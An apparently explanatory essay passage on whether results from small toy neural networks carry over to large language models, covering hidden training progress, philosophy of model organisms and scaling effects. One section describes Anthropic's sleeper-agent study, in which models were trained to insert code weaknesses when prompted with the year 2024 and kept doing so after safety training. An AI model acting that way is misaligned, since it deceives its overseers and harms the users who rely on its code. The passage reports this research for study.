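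In 2023, Angelica Chen and colleagues retrained a larger network, the language model BERT, which has about 110 million parameters. They tracked attention heads that link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. These heads appeared abruptly, and soon afterwards the model improved sharply on tests of grammar. When the researchers suppressed the heads during training, the model's grammar got worse. The internal change therefore came before the ability and helped to produce it, but it was sudden, unlike the steady growth in the parity networks.

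In 2025, Ziyue Li and colleagues examined saved versions of OLMoE, a model with about seven billion parameters. Its layers send each piece of text through a few of many specialised sub-networks. After the model's loss on some training examples had stopped falling, the routes that different examples took kept becoming more alike, and its performance on related tests improved. In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues took models that still failed a task and gave them extra training on it. From the results, they could predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computation would succeed without the extra training.

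None of these researchers simply reused the measure from parity, the largest distance that any weight has moved. A language model learns thousands of things at once, so its weights keep moving whether or not a particular ability is developing. Some evidence from larger models supports the idea that the loss can hide progress, but researchers have to find a new measure for each ability, often after they know that the ability appears. Hidden progress is possible in a large model because it shares a training rule with the small one, but researchers can't tell from that rule where to look.

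### What networks have in place of ancestry

Philosophers have asked a related question about deep networks as models of human and animal minds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hardalupas argued in 2021 that such networks are better seen as Krogh organisms, which are useful for particular problems, as the squid's axon is, than as model organisms. A fruit fly belongs to a group of species with a shared history, which gives biologists some idea of how widely a result might apply. Deep networks share no such history with animals, so there is no principled way to say which minds a finding about a network applies to.

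A transformer with two layers and one with a hundred contain attention heads of the same design, and both are trained by gradient descent, so a researcher can at least say which systems a finding about attention heads is supposed to cover. But researchers choose tasks such as modular addition or parity because they make one phenomenon easy to study, just as physiologists chose the squid for its giant axon. That convenience is no reason to think that networks trained on text behave the same way. Findings from a system chosen for convenience can still hold widely, as some from the squid did, but others had to check them in other animals.

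Simon and colleagues describe evidence that networks with different designs become alike. Two kinds of image generator, given the same random starting noise, produced nearly identical pictures. Language models and vision models also represent things in increasingly similar ways as they get larger and better. If this were true in general, it could help justify applying findings from one network to another, as common ancestry does for organisms. Simon and colleagues caution that the apparent similarity depends heavily on how researchers measure it. Because the similarity increases with size, it also supports inferences between two large models better than inferences from a small model to a large one.

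### Changing one feature at a time

Critics of toy models say that what works in one may not work in a real model, or may work there for a different reason. Ziming Liu, a physicist who studies neural networks, responds in the blog post *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?* that physicists have to take the world's data as they find them, whereas AI researchers can simplify the network, the data, both or neither.

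| | Simple data | Complex data |
|---|---|---|
| Simple network | Most mathematical theory of learning | Testing whether real data have a suspected structure |
| Complex network | Controlled tasks for realistic language models | Mainstream AI |

Liu counts everything except mainstream AI as a toy model. He proposes connecting a toy to the real system through small steps that each change one feature. If the behaviour changes, the researcher knows which step to study. In one of his examples, a student had seen an odd effect in an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The effect also appeared in a small network trained on points in a plane, but nobody could tell whether the cause was the same. Liu suggested keeping the realistic network and cutting the data to ten pictures, one from each category.

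This is close to Steel's process tracing, with the advantage that researchers can build the intermediate systems. *Convergent Evolution* trained networks on addition, an intermediate step between a modular-addition network and a language model, and found that how numbers are split matters.

Changing one feature at a time can mislead if two features matter only in combination. If a toy system and a real one differ in five features, there are 32 possible combinations, and changing the features one by one tests only six of them. If an effect requires both more layers and varied data, a researcher who adds the layers first will see nothing happen, and will then credit the effect to the data alone. Making the same changes in a different order would reveal the mistake.

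### Models trained to show a fault

Some AI safety researchers deliberately train a model to have a fault and also call the result a "model organism". In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, which persisted most strongly in the largest models. This is good evidence that safety training can leave such a fault in place, but it is no evidence that the fault would arise by itself, because the researchers put it there, much as others insert human genes into mice to study Alzheimer's disease. Building in the fault makes research much more productive, since the researchers know what is wrong and can check whether a method finds it, but it also adds a difference between the model and its target.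 Another team at Anthropic found that a very simple detector could tell when these models were about to misbehave, and warned that this might result from how the fault was inserted. A fault that developed during ordinary training might be harder to detect.

### Whether to work on large models directly

Critics often object that results from small networks haven't been shown to hold in language models. Defenders answer that a science usually starts with something simple enough to understand. Gregor Mendel worked out rules of heredity with peas, whose traits he could separate and count. Researchers can sometimes trace everything a small network has learned. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) analyse the signs of small networks' weights to explain how the networks compute logical formulas. On this view, researchers should claim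 no more than they have shown, but a finding can be worth knowing before anyone tests it in a large model, just as it was worth knowing that Folkman's drugs cured mice before anyone had tried them on people.

Simon and colleagues go further and argue that a general theory of deep learning is emerging. One of their five kinds of evidence is simplified settings that theorists can solve exactly. They address the objection that these settings are primitive compared with language models. They accept that a theory of a whole language model will take a long time, but argue that partial theories, such as the rules for learning rates, are already useful. They also report that solvable settings can give misleading results. For example, one setting that treats a network's output as a linear function of its parameters often greatly overestimates how much data a real network needs, because it leaves out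 the network's ability to develop new internal features.

Critics argue that some phenomena appear only in large networks. The Transmitter acknowledges this in its defence of toy models, citing deep vision networks, whose successive layers seem to represent edges, then shapes, then whole objects. A network with three neurons is too small for such a sequence. In 2023 Jerry Wei and colleagues gave language models examples with reversed labels, such as a positive film review marked "negative". The largest models learned to follow the reversed labels, while smaller ones mostly kept to the usual meaning. A researcher who had tested only the smaller models would have been wrong to assume that the larger ones behaved the same way.

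Simon and colleagues note that researchers who study the internal mechanisms of networks have recently split into an ambitious camp, which wants a full explanation, and a pragmatic camp, which wants methods that work in particular cases. Nanda, whose team explained the modular-addition network, has moved towards the pragmatic camp. In December 2025, he and his colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that they were shifting their focus from complete explanations to problems they could test directly on current models.

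This is a reasonable choice for someone who wants to know how a particular assistant behaves, especially when open models with billions of parameters are free to download. As with Centaur, though, researchers who want to check a method still need smaller networks. The critics' point is strongest when the small network lacks the phenomenon altogether. A researcher who studies one anyway, because it is easy to study, is open to the streetlight objection.

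Findings from large networks can also fail to hold in small ones. Simon and colleagues expect a theory of realistic networks to fail in many small, handcrafted cases, and they accept this in exchange for a simple theory of the networks that people use. If they are right, some findings from parity or modular addition will apply to little beyond those tasks.
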